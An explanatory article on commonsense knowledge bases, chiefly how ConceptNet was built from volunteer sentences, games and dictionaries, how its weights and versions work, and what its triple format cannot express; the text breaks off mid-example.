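# Commonsense knowledge bases: how ConceptNet and similar resources were built, what they leave out, and whether they can give machines common sense

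## Why machines were thought to need a store of everyday facts

A commonsense knowledge base is a collection of everyday facts that a computer program can search. One entry might record that a net is for catching fish, another that lemons are sour. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on such collections since the 1980s. The most widely used, ConceptNet, draws its facts from volunteers, online games and dictionaries. Researchers built these collections because they thought programs lacked the vast number of facts that people rely on every day but almost never say aloud, so somebody would have to write them down.

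Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, use "common sense" to mean the millions of basic facts and understandings that most people possess, rather than good judgement, its meaning in ordinary speech. Examples are that you usually have to turn the doorknob before a door will open, and that a friend may be upset if you forget their birthday. Speakers leave such facts out because they assume everyone already knows them, which makes the facts hard to pick up from text.

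What counts as commonsense knowledge is partly a matter of choice. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, defines it as roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world, including time and space, objects and substances, plants and animals, and other people and how they behave. The definition excludes school learning and most specialist knowledge. It includes the fact that people play cards for fun, but not that a king beats a jack. Davis acknowledges that this seven-year-old is a middle-class, English-speaking city child in a rich country in the present century. Other groups of people may not share all of that child's commonsense knowledge.

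### What a reader supplies

*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) describes someone who sticks a pin in a carrot and pulls it out again, after which "it had a hole". People know that "it" means the carrot. They also know that a polyester shirt is no substitute for lettuce in a salad. Programs of that time could not reliably make such judgements. Current language models handle both examples easily, but the case for a store of everyday facts developed long before they existed.

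A longer example shows how many facts one small inference can use. A customer in a restaurant finishes eating, puts some money on the table and walks out. Anyone who has eaten out in the United States knows why: the money is a tip for the waiter. To reach that answer a person draws on at least these facts, none of which the description mentions:

- Customers in a restaurant pay for their food, usually after eating it.
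- A waiter brings the food, but the payment for the meal goes to the owner.
- Customers often give the waiter some extra money.
- People value money and seldom walk away from it for no reason.
- The waiter will come back to clear the table.

Without the third fact, the money looks like payment for the meal, and without the last, it has no obvious recipient. In a country where nobody tips, an onlooker might well run after the customer to return the money.

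Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, organized facts of this kind into "scripts", which describe the normal sequence of actions in a familiar situation. The restaurant script has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. In the last, the customer asks for the check, tips the waitress, walks to the cashier and pays. Scripts also explain why a story can open with John going into a restaurant and then mention "the waitress" without introducing her. The word "restaurant" has already called up the script, which includes a waitress.

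A program with the script could infer events that a very short story leaves out. *The Space Structuring Model* gives this example: "Seana went to a restaurant. She ordered chicken. She left a large tip." Readers assume that Seana also sat down, ate the chicken, paid the check and went out.

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested whether people really share these sequences or whether Schank had just written down one person's idea of a restaurant. They asked Stanford undergraduates to list about twenty things people generally do in a familiar situation. Thirty-three students did the restaurant. Of the 730 actions they wrote down, only four were listed by just one student, and at least a quarter of the students included leaving a tip. In a further experiment, people read stories that mentioned some steps of a routine and skipped others, and afterwards they tended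 to confuse the skipped steps with the ones they had read. So readers do seem to know the unstated facts and use them when they read. As Bower and colleagues acknowledge, though, the agreement comes from a very uniform group of people.

### Knowing a fact and using it

To use a list of facts, a program must pick out the relevant ones and combine them, an ability usually called commonsense reasoning. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) gives an example that lists the facts and the reasoning rules separately. A person types "My cat is sick" into a search engine. The program has seven facts, including that a cat is a kind of pet, that people care about their pets and that a veterinarian helps sick animals. It also has eight rules for turning sentences into new sentences. Under one rule, if a cat is a kind of pet, then whatever the program knows about "my cat" also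 applies to "my pet". Applying the rules in turn, the program infers that the person's pet is sick, that the person cares about the pet and so wants it to be healthy, and finally "I want to call a veterinarian". It then searches the web for "call a veterinarian", which is far more useful than the original query.

The demonstration is tidy but has a gap. The stored fact is about sick animals, while the printed chain of inference applies it to sick pets. This step requires knowing that pets are animals, which is not one of the seven facts. A human author can easily make this mistake, because people don't think to state facts like this.

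The line between facts and reasoning is also less firm than the two lists make it look. One of the eight rules turns "I care about" something into "I want" it "to be healthy". This rule is just as much an everyday fact about people, and another programmer could have stored it as one.

Commonsense knowledge also differs from the contents of an encyclopedia, which mostly concern particular people, places and events. Davis quotes an account of the theft of the Mona Lisa in 1911. An encyclopedia would record that the painting hung in the Louvre, but readers need common sense to know that paintings don't literally vanish, so somebody must have taken this one. The quoted passage never says so outright. When the Open Mind Common Sense project asked volunteers for common sense, some of them typed in geography. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation in which judges classed about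 47 per cent of the contributed statements as general, like "Dew is wet", and 16 per cent as specific facts, like "Eritrea is part of Africa", leaving more than a third in neither class.

### From the Advice Taker to a database nobody could build

The idea of writing such facts down for a machine goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He presented a proposal for a program with common sense, the Advice Taker, at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published it the following year. In a progress report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky describe it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. Ordinary programs take commands, but the Advice Taker would also accept statements about how things are and work out the immediate consequences of what it knew.

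Storing knowledge as statements is useful because one statement can serve many purposes. McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the fact that two objects make a noise when they collide. A program could use it to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain a silence (brakes squealed but there was no crash, so the cars must have missed each other). An instruction that tells a robot how to bang two pans together only helps it make a noise. The same essay discusses MYCIN, a medical program that had many rules for working out which bacterium is causing an illness but lacked the background knowledge that makes sense of them, and had no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

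Few people tried to build the Advice Taker. McCarthy names one main attempt in the years that followed, a 1964 Harvard doctoral dissertation, and explains that his own plan was to learn first how to express commonsense knowledge in logic, which took longer than expected. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, which replaced his 1971 Turing Award lecture fifteen years later, concluded that "no one knows how to make a general database of common sense knowledge" for any program that needs it. Such a database would cover what a robot has to know about moving objects around, what a person can be expected to know about their own family, and how buying and selling work.

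Size was one obstacle. Marvin Minsky, who planned the Advice Taker with McCarthy, once guessed that common sense might come to 30 or 60 million things, a figure that Liu and Singh repeat. McCarthy worried more that everyday statements almost always have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins and dead birds don't, nor does a bird with its feet in concrete, and the list of exceptions has no end. "Birds fly" is a default generalization, a statement that typically holds but allows exceptions. By the 1980s, logicians had developed ways to handle these, in effect by letting a program assume that a bird flies unless the facts at hand show something abnormal about it. McCarthy thought this was a real advance but still found the general database elusive, because people could always think of situations in which a given set of statements didn't apply. He thought the problem of how general to make a statement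 would come up in any way of writing the knowledge down, not just in logic.

By then Douglas Lenat had already started the largest attempt, Cyc, in 1984, with specialists writing everyday knowledge by hand in formal logic. The other main approach came from Push Singh at MIT, who reasoned that every ordinary person already has this knowledge, and that the web had made it possible to ask them for it in plain English.

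### Triples, graphs and models

Crowdsourcing, or collecting facts from many volunteers or paid workers over the internet, yields sentences that can phrase the same fact in many ways. The builders of most later resources therefore reduced each fact to a triple, which consists of a first term, a relation and a second term. An example from ConceptNet is (restaurant, UsedFor, satisfy hunger). The terms are words or short phrases, and the relation comes from a short fixed list that includes IsA, AtLocation and UsedFor. Triples are also called assertions or edges. A triple may also carry a weight, a number that indicates how strongly its sources support it.

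Triples that share a term join to form a commonsense knowledge graph, in which the terms are points and the relations are labels on the links between them. Liu and Singh consider the sentence "I got fired today", which contains no word for an unpleasant feeling. A graph might link getting fired to having no money, and money to paying for food and shelter. A program that follows those links has some grounds for treating the sentence as bad news. This conclusion is also a default, since some people are glad to lose a job they dislike.

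Two other ways of holding knowledge use numbers in place of statements. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a program computes these lists, often from large amounts of text, so that related words get similar ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that "lemon" is (0.9, 0.1), "lime" is (0.8, 0.2) and "senator" is (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*:

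cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*u*| is the length of *u* when the list is drawn as an arrow from the origin. Lemon and lime score about 0.99, while lemon and senator score about 0.22. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of entries per word. The score shows that lemons and limes are related, but not how, whereas a triple specifies the relation.

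A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, that has learned to predict text. It picks up many facts in the process but keeps no list of them. Davis says that in neural networks generally, a single setting can only occasionally be matched to a recognisable feature of the world. Anyone can look up whether a graph contains a given triple and delete it if it is false, but the usual way to find out whether a language model has learned a fact is to ask it, and the answer can depend on the wording of the question.

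Four resources appear often in the literature. The dates below are from the lecture slides *Commonsense resources*. MIT Media Lab's *Common sense for artificial intelligence* also dates the start of Open Mind Common Sense to 1999, while Singh (2000) announced the public website on 7 September 2000 in *Open Mind Commonsense Corpus*.

- 1984: Cyc, everyday knowledge that specialists write in formal logic.
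- 1999: Open Mind Common Sense, plain English sentences from volunteers on the web.
- 2004: ConceptNet, a graph that a program extracts from those sentences.
- 2019: ATOMIC, a graph of the causes and effects of everyday events.

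## How ConceptNet turns people's sentences into a graph

ConceptNet began as a way to let programs search the sentences that volunteers had typed for Open Mind Common Sense. The first example listed in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) is "A net is used for catching fish", which becomes the triple (net, UsedFor, catching fish). Getting from sentence to triple involved a web form, a list of sentence patterns, rules for tidying phrases and a record of who supplied what.

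### The form and the patterns

The Open Mind Common Sense site had 30 activities, each for a different kind of everyday knowledge. In some, volunteers described a typical situation or told a short story about an ordinary activity. In many others they completed a sentence, such as "A knife is used for ..." or "The effect of eating food is ...". *ConceptNet 3* (Havasi, Speer and Alonso) describes a template with two gaps, "___ can be used to ___", which a volunteer might fill with "a pen" and "write", or "take the dog for a walk" and "get exercise". Volunteers could also type their own sentences, but the site limited the length to keep the grammar simple.

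By 2004, four years after the site opened, Liu and Singh counted over 700,000 sentences from more than 14,000 people. Collection slowed after that. Singh's 2005 lecture slides list 750,000 facts from 15,000 people, and the university slides *Collective acquisition of common sense knowledge* report a total of over a million sentences and describe the project as active until 2013.

Somebody who completes the template "A net is used for ..." has already chosen the relation, so a program only has to spot the fixed words. Liu and Singh's version, ConceptNet 2, needed about fifty rules to turn the sentences into assertions. In ConceptNet 3, a program corrects common spelling mistakes, splits up sentences that have several clauses, and then compares each one with an ordered list of patterns. The pattern for UsedFor is a noun phrase, the words "is used for" and a verb phrase. Grammar software identifies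 the phrases. "A net is used for catching fish" matches this pattern, so the program records a UsedFor link between "a net" and "catching fish". Similarly, "The effect of ... is ..." gives EffectOf, and "You make ... by ..." gives CreatedBy.

Sentences that people wrote freely are harder to handle. Many have the form "X is Y", which can mean several things. Havasi and colleagues found "Babies are fun" and "An umbrella is waterproof" among the IsA links, which are meant to show that one thing is a kind of another. A sentence that fits no pattern can still enter the graph under a vague relation, which records only that its terms are related. In ConceptNet 2, three vague relations covered about 1.25 million of the 1.6 million assertions, and the remaining 400,000 or so specified a use, a place, a cause or something similar.

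Liu and Singh say they arrived at their twenty relations "quite organically", from the templates on the site and patterns they noticed in the free text. The questions that Singh's group put on a web page in 2000 therefore strongly influenced which kinds of fact the graph could hold. One exception is CreatedBy, which Havasi and colleagues added to match a linguistic theory in which part of a noun's meaning is how the thing comes into being. They had no examples of it yet, so they wrote new templates to collect some.

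The ConceptNet 2 program also produced assertions that nobody had typed. It extracted two assertions from "A lime is a sour fruit", that a lime is a fruit and that a lime is sour. If apples, bananas and peaches were all fruit and all sweet, it added that fruit is sweet. It counted these inferred assertions separately from the volunteers' own, and the software gave them less weight.

### One address for many phrasings

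The graph is only useful if "a net", "the net" and "nets" lead to the same place. In version 3, a program reduced each phrase in four steps:

1. Remove the punctuation.
2. Remove stop words, meaning very common words such as "an" and "of".
3. Cut each remaining word down to its stem.
4. Put the stems in alphabetical order.

"An endangered species of plant" becomes "endang plant speci", a form that served only to group phrases, so nobody had to read it. "Catching fish" and "catch a fish" both become "catch fish". The method also groups phrases that don't belong together. "Dog house" and "house dog" become the same term because the method ignores word order, and the stemming program cuts both "universe" and "university" to "univers". Havasi and colleagues knew that it grouped some phrases only because of accidents of spelling, but they thought this was the right level of detail for ordinary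 ambiguous text.

ConceptNet 5 gives every term an address. The program puts the text in lower case, joins the words with underscores and adds a prefix and a language code, so "United States" becomes `/c/en/united_states`. Relations have their own prefix and keep the same English name in every language. When a Portuguese speaker enters "O alimento é usado para comer" (food is used for eating), the link is still `/r/UsedFor`. Each assertion also has an address, made up of the addresses of its parts. ConceptNet's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, gives `/a/[/r/UsedFor/,/c/en/example/,/c/en/explain/]` as the address for the assertion that an example is used to explain something.

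Up to version 5.4, ConceptNet used a program called a lemmatizer to reduce English words to a base form, so "United States" had the address `/c/en/unite_state`, and "drive" and "driving" were one term. Speer and colleagues removed the lemmatizer in version 5.5, so people can now look up a word as it is normally written. This made some connections longer. In Speer and colleagues' example, the assertions (car, UsedFor, driving) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license) used to share a term, but now they connect only through a third assertion, (driving, FormOf, drive).

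The removal makes the net harder to find. "Catch fish" and "catching fish" used to be the same term and are now separate. FormOf links an inflected word to its root, but a phrase such as "catching fish" may well have no such link, in which case a program that looks up "catch fish" will miss the net. Speer (2020) gives a similar case in *ConceptNet in Context*, where the graph records that people recycle glass, using the word "recycled", and a program that reads "recyclable materials" finds no match. Speer advised matching loosely, perhaps by comparing word embeddings. Users also have to prepare their text exactly as ConceptNet's own software does, so "SETTINGS" must become "settings", not "setting" or "set".

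An address usually identifies a spelling rather than a meaning, so the metal "lead" and the verb "lead" share an address unless the source gives the part of speech.

### Sources and weights

Each assertion comes with a record of where it came from. ConceptNet's *Graph structure* (2016), which documents version 5.4, uses "edge" and "assertion" for different things, though most writers treat them as the same. In that version an edge is a single piece of evidence. It often has two or more sources joined by "and", for example a particular volunteer and the web activity in which that person typed the sentence. If either was at fault, the edge may be wrong. The assertion is the claim that one or more edges support. Suppose one volunteer completes "A net is used for ..." and another types "You can use a net to catch fish". That makes two edges for one assertion, and the program joins their sources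 by "or", because either would be a reason to believe it:

(volunteer 1 and template) or (volunteer 2 and free text)

ConceptNet also records programs as sources. In an example on the project's blog, it links the French "graphe de connaissances" to "knowledge graph" and lists as sources both the French edition of Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, and wikiparsec, the program that read the entry. The developers hoped to use these records eventually to work out which sources were the most and least reliable, by dividing the credit or blame for each link among its sources.

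Every edge also has a weight, and an assertion combines the weights of its edges. Quan Liu (2015) asked about these weights on the project's mailing list in *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?* Speer replied that an assertion gets a higher weight if several people in one source entered it or if it appears in several sources, and later clarified that its weight is the sum of the weights from all the sources that support it.

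*w*(assertion) = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

The values on the right are ad hoc, chosen by whoever wrote the code to import each source, and Speer didn't think the group had ever published the details. A weight of 2 therefore doesn't mean an assertion is twice as likely to be true as one with a weight of 1. In 2018 another user, Dimitris Diochnos, went through the code and the data and posted the usual values, including 1.0 for an Open Mind sentence and 0.25 or 1.0 for a Wiktionary entry. Diochnos also asked whether people should discard everything below some threshold, but nobody replied in the thread.

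The weight also depends on more than the number of people who support an assertion. On one page of strongly supported assertions, ConceptNet gives (telephone, UsedFor, communicate) a weight of 9.38 and credits 22 volunteers. (keyboard, UsedFor, typing) has a weight of 9.17 with 20 volunteers, and (buy something, HasPrerequisite, have money) has the same weight with only 14. In ConceptNet's *Edge list*, the assertion that football is a sport people play has three supporters and a weight of 2.83. The squares of these weights, and of others listed near them, are very close to whole numbers, such as 88, 84, 68 and 8. This suggests that the program publishes the square root of a total, so the twentieth supporter adds much less than the second, though Speer's explanation on the mailing list doesn't mention this step.

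### What a negative weight means

In ConceptNet 3, a statement started with a score of 1, for the person who entered it. Other users could raise or lower the score by one point, and it also rose whenever someone else typed an equivalent sentence. Most of the points came from this repetition. The top English statement, "Dogs are a kind of animal", came from 101 people independently, and the top Portuguese one, that people sleep when they are tired, came from 318. Havasi and colleagues suspected that the Portuguese sentences matched more often because people had entered them all through templates.

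A score of zero or less means that users thought the statement unreliable, not that the opposite is true. Most statements with such scores were unhelpful or meaningless, like "Joe is a cat" or "A garage is for asdfghjkl". Somebody who votes against "Joe is a cat" is probably objecting that nobody knows who Joe is, so a program has no basis for concluding from the vote that Joe is not a cat.

Version 3 therefore marked denials with a second number, the polarity, which was 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a denial. "People don't want to be hurt" has a polarity of −1 and a high positive score, because many users agreed with it. About 1.8 per cent of the English assertions were denials, and 4.4 per cent of the Portuguese ones. Version 5 instead marks a denial in the name of the relation. ConceptNet's *Relations* (2019) lists four such relations with data: NotDesires, NotUsedFor, NotCapableOf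 and NotHasProperty. It isn't clear whether statements with bad scores survived the move to version 5. Diochnos found no English Open Mind assertion with a weight under 1, which is consistent with the import leaving them out, but nobody on the mailing list confirmed it.

### Games in place of forms

Only some people are willing to fill in forms for a research project. Luis von Ahn, Mihir Kedia and Manuel Blum designed the online word game Verbosity, described in 2006, to collect the same kind of facts from people playing for fun. One player sees a secret word, say "net", and gives hints by completing templates such as "it is used for ...", while the partner types guesses. Players who want to win have a reason to give accurate, typical hints, and a correct guess is some evidence that the hints made sense to a second person, which a form can't provide. But a hint such as "it sounds like 'bet'"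 can help the partner guess without being a fact about nets, and the ConceptNet developers had to write filters for bad answers from the game.

Verbosity also differs in how its facts are weighted. The other sources have one or two standard weights, while Diochnos counted 4,875 different weights for Verbosity, from 0.1 to 15.414. These depend on a score whose meaning was not clear from the code.

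The data from Verbosity entered ConceptNet in September 2009, according to the project's old blog, ConceptNet (2010). The same release contained the first Chinese data, from collaborators in Taiwan. Researchers there also collected facts through games, including one about a pet, and the game nadya.jp collected them in Japanese.

Sister projects collected statements through ordinary forms. One at the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil opened in 2005 and had over 160,000 Portuguese statements by the time of version 3. Another, GlobalMind, collected statements in Korean, Japanese and Chinese from 2006 and encouraged users to translate between these languages and English. Its data helped the developers get started in several languages, but they removed it in version 5.5 because they weren't confident enough of its quality.

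### Dictionaries and other reference works

The rest of the graph comes from works other people compiled, most of them for other purposes. Diochnos found the weights below for a single edge in version 5.6.

| Source | What ConceptNet takes from it | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wiktionary | Definitions, synonyms, translations and word forms in many languages | 0.25 or 1.0 |
| WordNet | Kinds, parts and synonyms from a database that experts built at Princeton, with parallel versions in other languages | 1.0 or 2.0 |
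| OpenCyc | The hierarchy of kinds from Cyc, without its logical rules | 1.0 |
| DBPedia | A selection of facts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles | 0.5 or 1.0 |

Version 5.5 also draws on JMDict, a Japanese dictionary with translations into several languages.

These sources use different formats, so every import involves decisions. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms that it treats as interchangeable. According to an older ConceptNet FAQ, the developers undid this grouping, made synonymy a relation like any other, and gave WordNet a high weight because it is usually accurate. Imported terms link to their original entries through the relation ExternalURL, so users can check what the source had before the conversion.

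### Twenty-one million edges, mostly from one dictionary

Version 5.5 has over 21 million edges and over 8 million terms. About 1.5 million of the terms are English, and 83 languages have at least 10,000 terms each. Roughly 86 per cent of the edges, 18.1 million, come from Wiktionary, which contributes facts such as that *studený* is Czech for "cold" or that "leaves" is a form of "leaf". Only about three million edges come from everything else, including WordNet and the Japanese dictionary. The total is therefore a poor measure of progress towards the 30 or 60 million things that Minsky guessed common sense might come to, because he didn't have facts like those from Wiktionary in mind.

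Speer and colleagues credit Wiktionary with most of the large multilingual vocabulary, and Open Mind Common Sense and the games with much of the graph's character. Most of the links with a specific relation, like UsedFor or HasPrerequisite, are between everyday terms. A less common word usually has only general ones, like Synonym or RelatedTo. The entry for "net", for example, includes what people do with one, but the entry for an obscure word may list little more than synonyms and related words.

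Speer and colleagues put the number of core relations at 36 but list 35, leaving out HasSubevent. The 2019 documentation has 34, because by then the developers regarded a few as leftovers to merge into others. InstanceOf, for instance, should be part of IsA, since everyday language seldom separates "an example of" from "a type of". The 34 fall roughly into these groups:

| Group | Relations | Example |
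|---|---|---|
| What a thing is and consists of | IsA, HasProperty, PartOf, HasA, MadeOf, SymbolOf | (bottle, MadeOf, plastic) |
| Place | AtLocation, LocatedNear | (butter, AtLocation, refrigerator) |
| Use, ability and origin | UsedFor, CapableOf, ReceivesAction, CreatedBy | (bridge, UsedFor, cross water) |
| Events and their order | Causes, HasSubevent, HasFirstSubevent, HasLastSubevent, HasPrerequisite | (dream, HasPrerequisite, sleep) |
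| Wishes and goals | Desires, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal, ObstructedBy | (sleep, ObstructedBy, noise) |
| Words and their meanings | Synonym, Antonym, SimilarTo, DistinctFrom, DefinedAs, MannerOf, HasContext, FormOf, DerivedFrom, EtymologicallyRelatedTo, EtymologicallyDerivedFrom | (slept, FormOf, sleep) |
| Unspecified | RelatedTo | (learn, RelatedTo, erudition) |
| Link to another resource | ExternalURL | From "knowledge" to its DBPedia page |

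For most relations the order of the terms matters, and even the developers sometimes got it wrong. The 2019 documentation defines AtLocation backwards, with the first term as the place, although its example correctly puts butter before refrigerator. The definition of DerivedFrom is also reversed. In 2004 Liu and Singh printed an example of PartOf that makes a butterfly part of a wing. Seven relations, including Synonym and LocatedNear, hold in both directions, and the software has treated them that way since version 5.5.

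### From version 2 to version 5.8

ConceptNet's *Changelog* (2019) covers version 5.0 to version 5.7. Together with the developers' papers and blog posts, it gives this sequence:

| Version | Date | Main changes to the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2004 | 1.6 million assertions in English, 20 relations |
| 3 | 2007 | Votes, denials, Portuguese data |
| 4 | 2009, test release | Verbosity, first Chinese data |
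| 5.0 | October 2011 | New design, which the developers revised in 5.1 |
| 5.2 | September 2013 | JMDict added, ReVerb removed |
| 5.5 | November 2016 | Lemmatizer and GlobalMind removed, WordNet in many languages added |
| 5.6 | April 2018 | A Chinese dictionary and the names of emoji |
| 5.7 | April 2019 | New Japanese facts, finer distinctions between word senses |
| 5.8 | May 2020 | Offensive and obsolete dictionary senses filtered out, Indonesian separated from Malay |

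ReVerb, a program that extracts statements from web pages, was the only attempt in this list to get facts from ordinary text. The developers dropped it because they couldn't filter the results well enough, which supports the old worry that text is a poor source of what everybody knows. Volunteers and paid workers remained the better source for relations like UsedFor. For version 5.7, Naoki Otani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Kyoto University used machine translation and crowdsourcing to add 18,747 Japanese facts, mostly for relations on which data are hard to collect.

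Removing the lemmatizer unexpectedly broke some of the filters the developers used to remove some harmful statements by disruptive or confused volunteers. Those filters didn't match the new way of writing terms, so the statements came back until a fix in July 2017.

Wiktionary caused a different problem. A dictionary can define a slur and warn the reader about it, but a triple cannot include the warning. As a result, looking up an ordinary word could produce a list of hateful synonyms, as Speer (2021) describes in the *ConceptNet blog* post on version 5.8. That version leaves out definitions that Wiktionary labels with terms such as "offensive" and "slur", along with other edges that the developers exclude by hand. The filtering did not significantly change the graph's scores on standard tests of word meaning.

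Wiktionary's editors also change how they format entries, and each change can break the program that reads them. For version 5.8, Speer updated the French and German data from the 2016 versions to the 2020 ones, but the English data stayed the same because that edition's formatting had changed. Most of the graph comes from Wiktionary, so somebody has to keep repairing the program to keep the graph up to date.

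### Maintenance since 2021

For much of this period the work depended on Luminoso, a company that sells text-analysis software and employed Speer. According to ConceptNet when version 5.5 came out, the company used the graph as a base layer of general understanding in its own products. On 16 April 2021 Speer announced on the blog that it was Speer's last day at Luminoso, that Speer could no longer update the site there, and that ConceptNet would continue at a new address.

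Speer kept working on the project for a time, and edited the home page of its documentation, ConceptNet (2021), on 24 May of that year. Two weeks later a new user asked on the mailing list where to download version 5.8, since the documentation offered only 5.7 while the website was running 5.8. The thread, Basaldúa (2021), *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8*, has no reply. The programs that build the graph are on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account commonsense. As of September 2024, the main program had last changed in January 2023, and the scripts for running the website in April 2021.

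In 2026 the graph was still online but had stopped changing. In May its browsing pages showed results from version 5.8, and in August the newest post in the blog archive was Speer's from April 2021. In June the current code of PyKEEN, a library for machine learning on graphs, fetched the data file for version 5.7 from 2019. The lack of updates matters little for facts about nets and fish, or for most of what the volunteers typed, but the English dictionary entries are no newer than 2019, so the graph lacks words and meanings that have entered the language since.

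## What a triple can say, and what follows from several of them

The triple format itself is a more basic limit, and newer dictionary entries would not remove it. Take (fork, UsedFor, eating). People read it as complete because they fill in the rest themselves: a diner normally uses one fork, the kind with a handle and a few prongs, it works for pasta but not for soup, and in many countries people eat with chopsticks or their hands instead. The triple includes none of this, so a program has to find these details elsewhere or do without them.

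### Which forks, and how many

A statement in logic usually specifies whether it covers every fork or only some. A triple has no place for such a word, so this one has several possible readings:

- Somebody has eaten with every fork. This is false, because some forks are still in the shop.
- Somebody has eaten with at least one fork. This is true but nearly useless, since the same probably holds for screwdrivers.
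- People typically make forks for eating with. A volunteer who completes "A fork is used for ..." probably means this.

The last reading is a default generalization, and an ornamental fork doesn't refute it.

Davis and Marcus (2015) find that the links in a small piece of ConceptNet 3.5 differ widely in how often they hold. (eat, HasSubevent, swallow) always holds, (person, Desires, eat) often does, and (person, AtLocation, restaurant) does only occasionally. A link's weight doesn't measure how often it is true. Version 4 had a separate field for this, with values from "never" to "always" (Berger-Wolf, Diochnos and colleagues, *Commonsense knowledge bases and network analysis*). In version 5 the weight is the only number on a link.

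Even an exact frequency would not determine which generalizations people accept. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", a type of sentence linguists call a generic, although only adult females lay eggs and most ducks are not adult females. They reject "Ducks are female", which is true of at least as many ducks, since every duck that lays eggs is female. No minimum percentage can therefore account for both judgments. One explanation is that generics describe what is characteristic of a kind, and laying eggs is how ducks reproduce. The triple (duck, CapableOf, lay eggs) is then reasonable to record, but a program that applies it to a particular drake will be wrong.

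A volunteer could avoid the problem by entering (female duck, CapableOf, lay eggs), since terms can be phrases. But longer phrases usually have fewer links to the rest of the graph, and version 4 already had many poorly connected terms. Berger-Wolf and colleagues counted 279,497 English terms in that version. After they repeatedly removed every term with fewer than two links, only 41,659 remained, about 15 per cent.

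### Where and when a fact holds

Davis and Marcus also point to (cake, AtLocation, oven) and (cake, ReceivesAction, eat). Both can be true of a cake, but not at the same time. ConceptNet can order events with relations such as HasPrerequisite, but none of its relations attaches a time to another triple. Every assertion has its own address, so a triple could in principle refer to one, but in practice the relations connect words and phrases.

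Place and culture raise the same difficulty. A graph can contain both (fork, UsedFor, eating) and (chopsticks, UsedFor, eating) without indicating which to expect at a table in Osaka. The relation HasContext doesn't solve this, because it records the field in which people use a word, such as sailing, not the circumstances in which a fact is true. In some subjects, different circumstances can reverse a fact. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug that increases a gene's activity in one context and decreases it in another.

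### Denials

A statement missing from the graph isn't necessarily false, since perhaps nobody thought to enter it. To record that penguins can't fly, the graph needs an explicit denial, (penguin, NotCapableOf, fly). Denials made up about 3.5 per cent of the assertions in ConceptNet 4.

If the graph also has (penguin, IsA, bird) and (bird, CapableOf, fly), a program has grounds to conclude both that penguins can fly and that they can't. People go with the more specific fact, but that rule is not in the graph, so a programmer has to add it. Choosing the triple with the higher weight could easily give the wrong answer, because more volunteers have probably typed that birds fly than that penguins don't.

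A negative triple also doesn't specify how much it rules out. The triple (mushroom, NotHasProperty, edible) could mean that no mushrooms are edible or that some aren't, and (baby, NotCapableOf, talk) omits that babies later learn to. Most relations have no negative version, so ConceptNet has no direct way to record that penguins don't live at the North Pole.

### Words with several meanings

A word with several meanings, like "lead", usually has only one address in ConceptNet. Even an address for the noun alone covers a metal, a strap for a dog and the front position in a race. The address format in version 5.5 allowed finer distinctions, but Speer and colleagues were not yet using them.

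Davis and Marcus found the same problem with "cook", which is a profession in (cook, IsA, person) and an activity in (oven, UsedFor, cook). The label on a link can also be ambiguous. ConceptNet 3.5 recorded both a cook and a cake as UsedFor satisfying hunger. Davis and Marcus imagine a well-meaning robot that interprets the two links the same way and fricassees the cook to feed its owner.

The graph's structure gives some clues about meaning. Berger-Wolf and colleagues searched ConceptNet 4 for clusters of closely linked terms and found two overlapping clusters around "cut", for different senses of the word. A program might use such clusters to split a term into its senses, but only if the term has enough links.

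### More than two participants

A triple relates two terms, but many everyday facts involve more. Davis and Marcus give the example (restaurant, UsedFor, satisfy hunger), to which somebody might add (restaurant, UsedFor, make money). The customers satisfy their hunger and the owner makes the money, but the format has no place to record who benefits.

Breaking a larger fact into pairs loses information. In a restaurant, the customer gives a tip to the waiter and the payment for the meal to the owner. Splitting this fact into pairs produces four links: customer and tip, customer and payment, customer and waiter, customer and owner. The same four links would fit a restaurant where the owner gets the tip and the waiter gets the payment.

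Database designers often solve this by making the event a term and linking it to the giver, the recipient and the gift. ConceptNet has no relations for these roles. A volunteer can instead put participants inside a phrase, as in (customer, CapableOf, tip waiter), but a program that follows links treats "tip waiter" as a single unit. Similarly, a triple such as (stick pin in carrot, Causes, hole) would not record whether the hole is in the pin or the carrot.

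### Following one link after another

Liu and Singh gave their software a function called projection, which follows a single relation from term to term. Los Angeles is in California, California is in the United States and the United States is on Earth, so Los Angeles is on Earth. This is safe because location is transitive, meaning that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. The software treated cause and effect as transitive too, but most causal links hold only typically, so a chain becomes less reliable with each link. If each of three links held four times out of five, independently of the others, the chain would hold about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

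Chains that combine different relations can also give sensible results. Version 4 contains these two triples, in which the software has dropped the word "on" from "put on sunscreen":

- (heat, CausesDesire, go swim)
- (go swim, HasPrerequisite, put sunscreen)

Together, these triples suggest that hot weather gives people a reason to put on sunscreen. This conclusion is a default with exceptions, since nobody needs sunscreen at an indoor pool, but it is a good answer to why people use sunscreen in summer.

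The two triples about cooks look just as easy to combine:

- (oven, UsedFor, cook)
- (cook, IsA, person)

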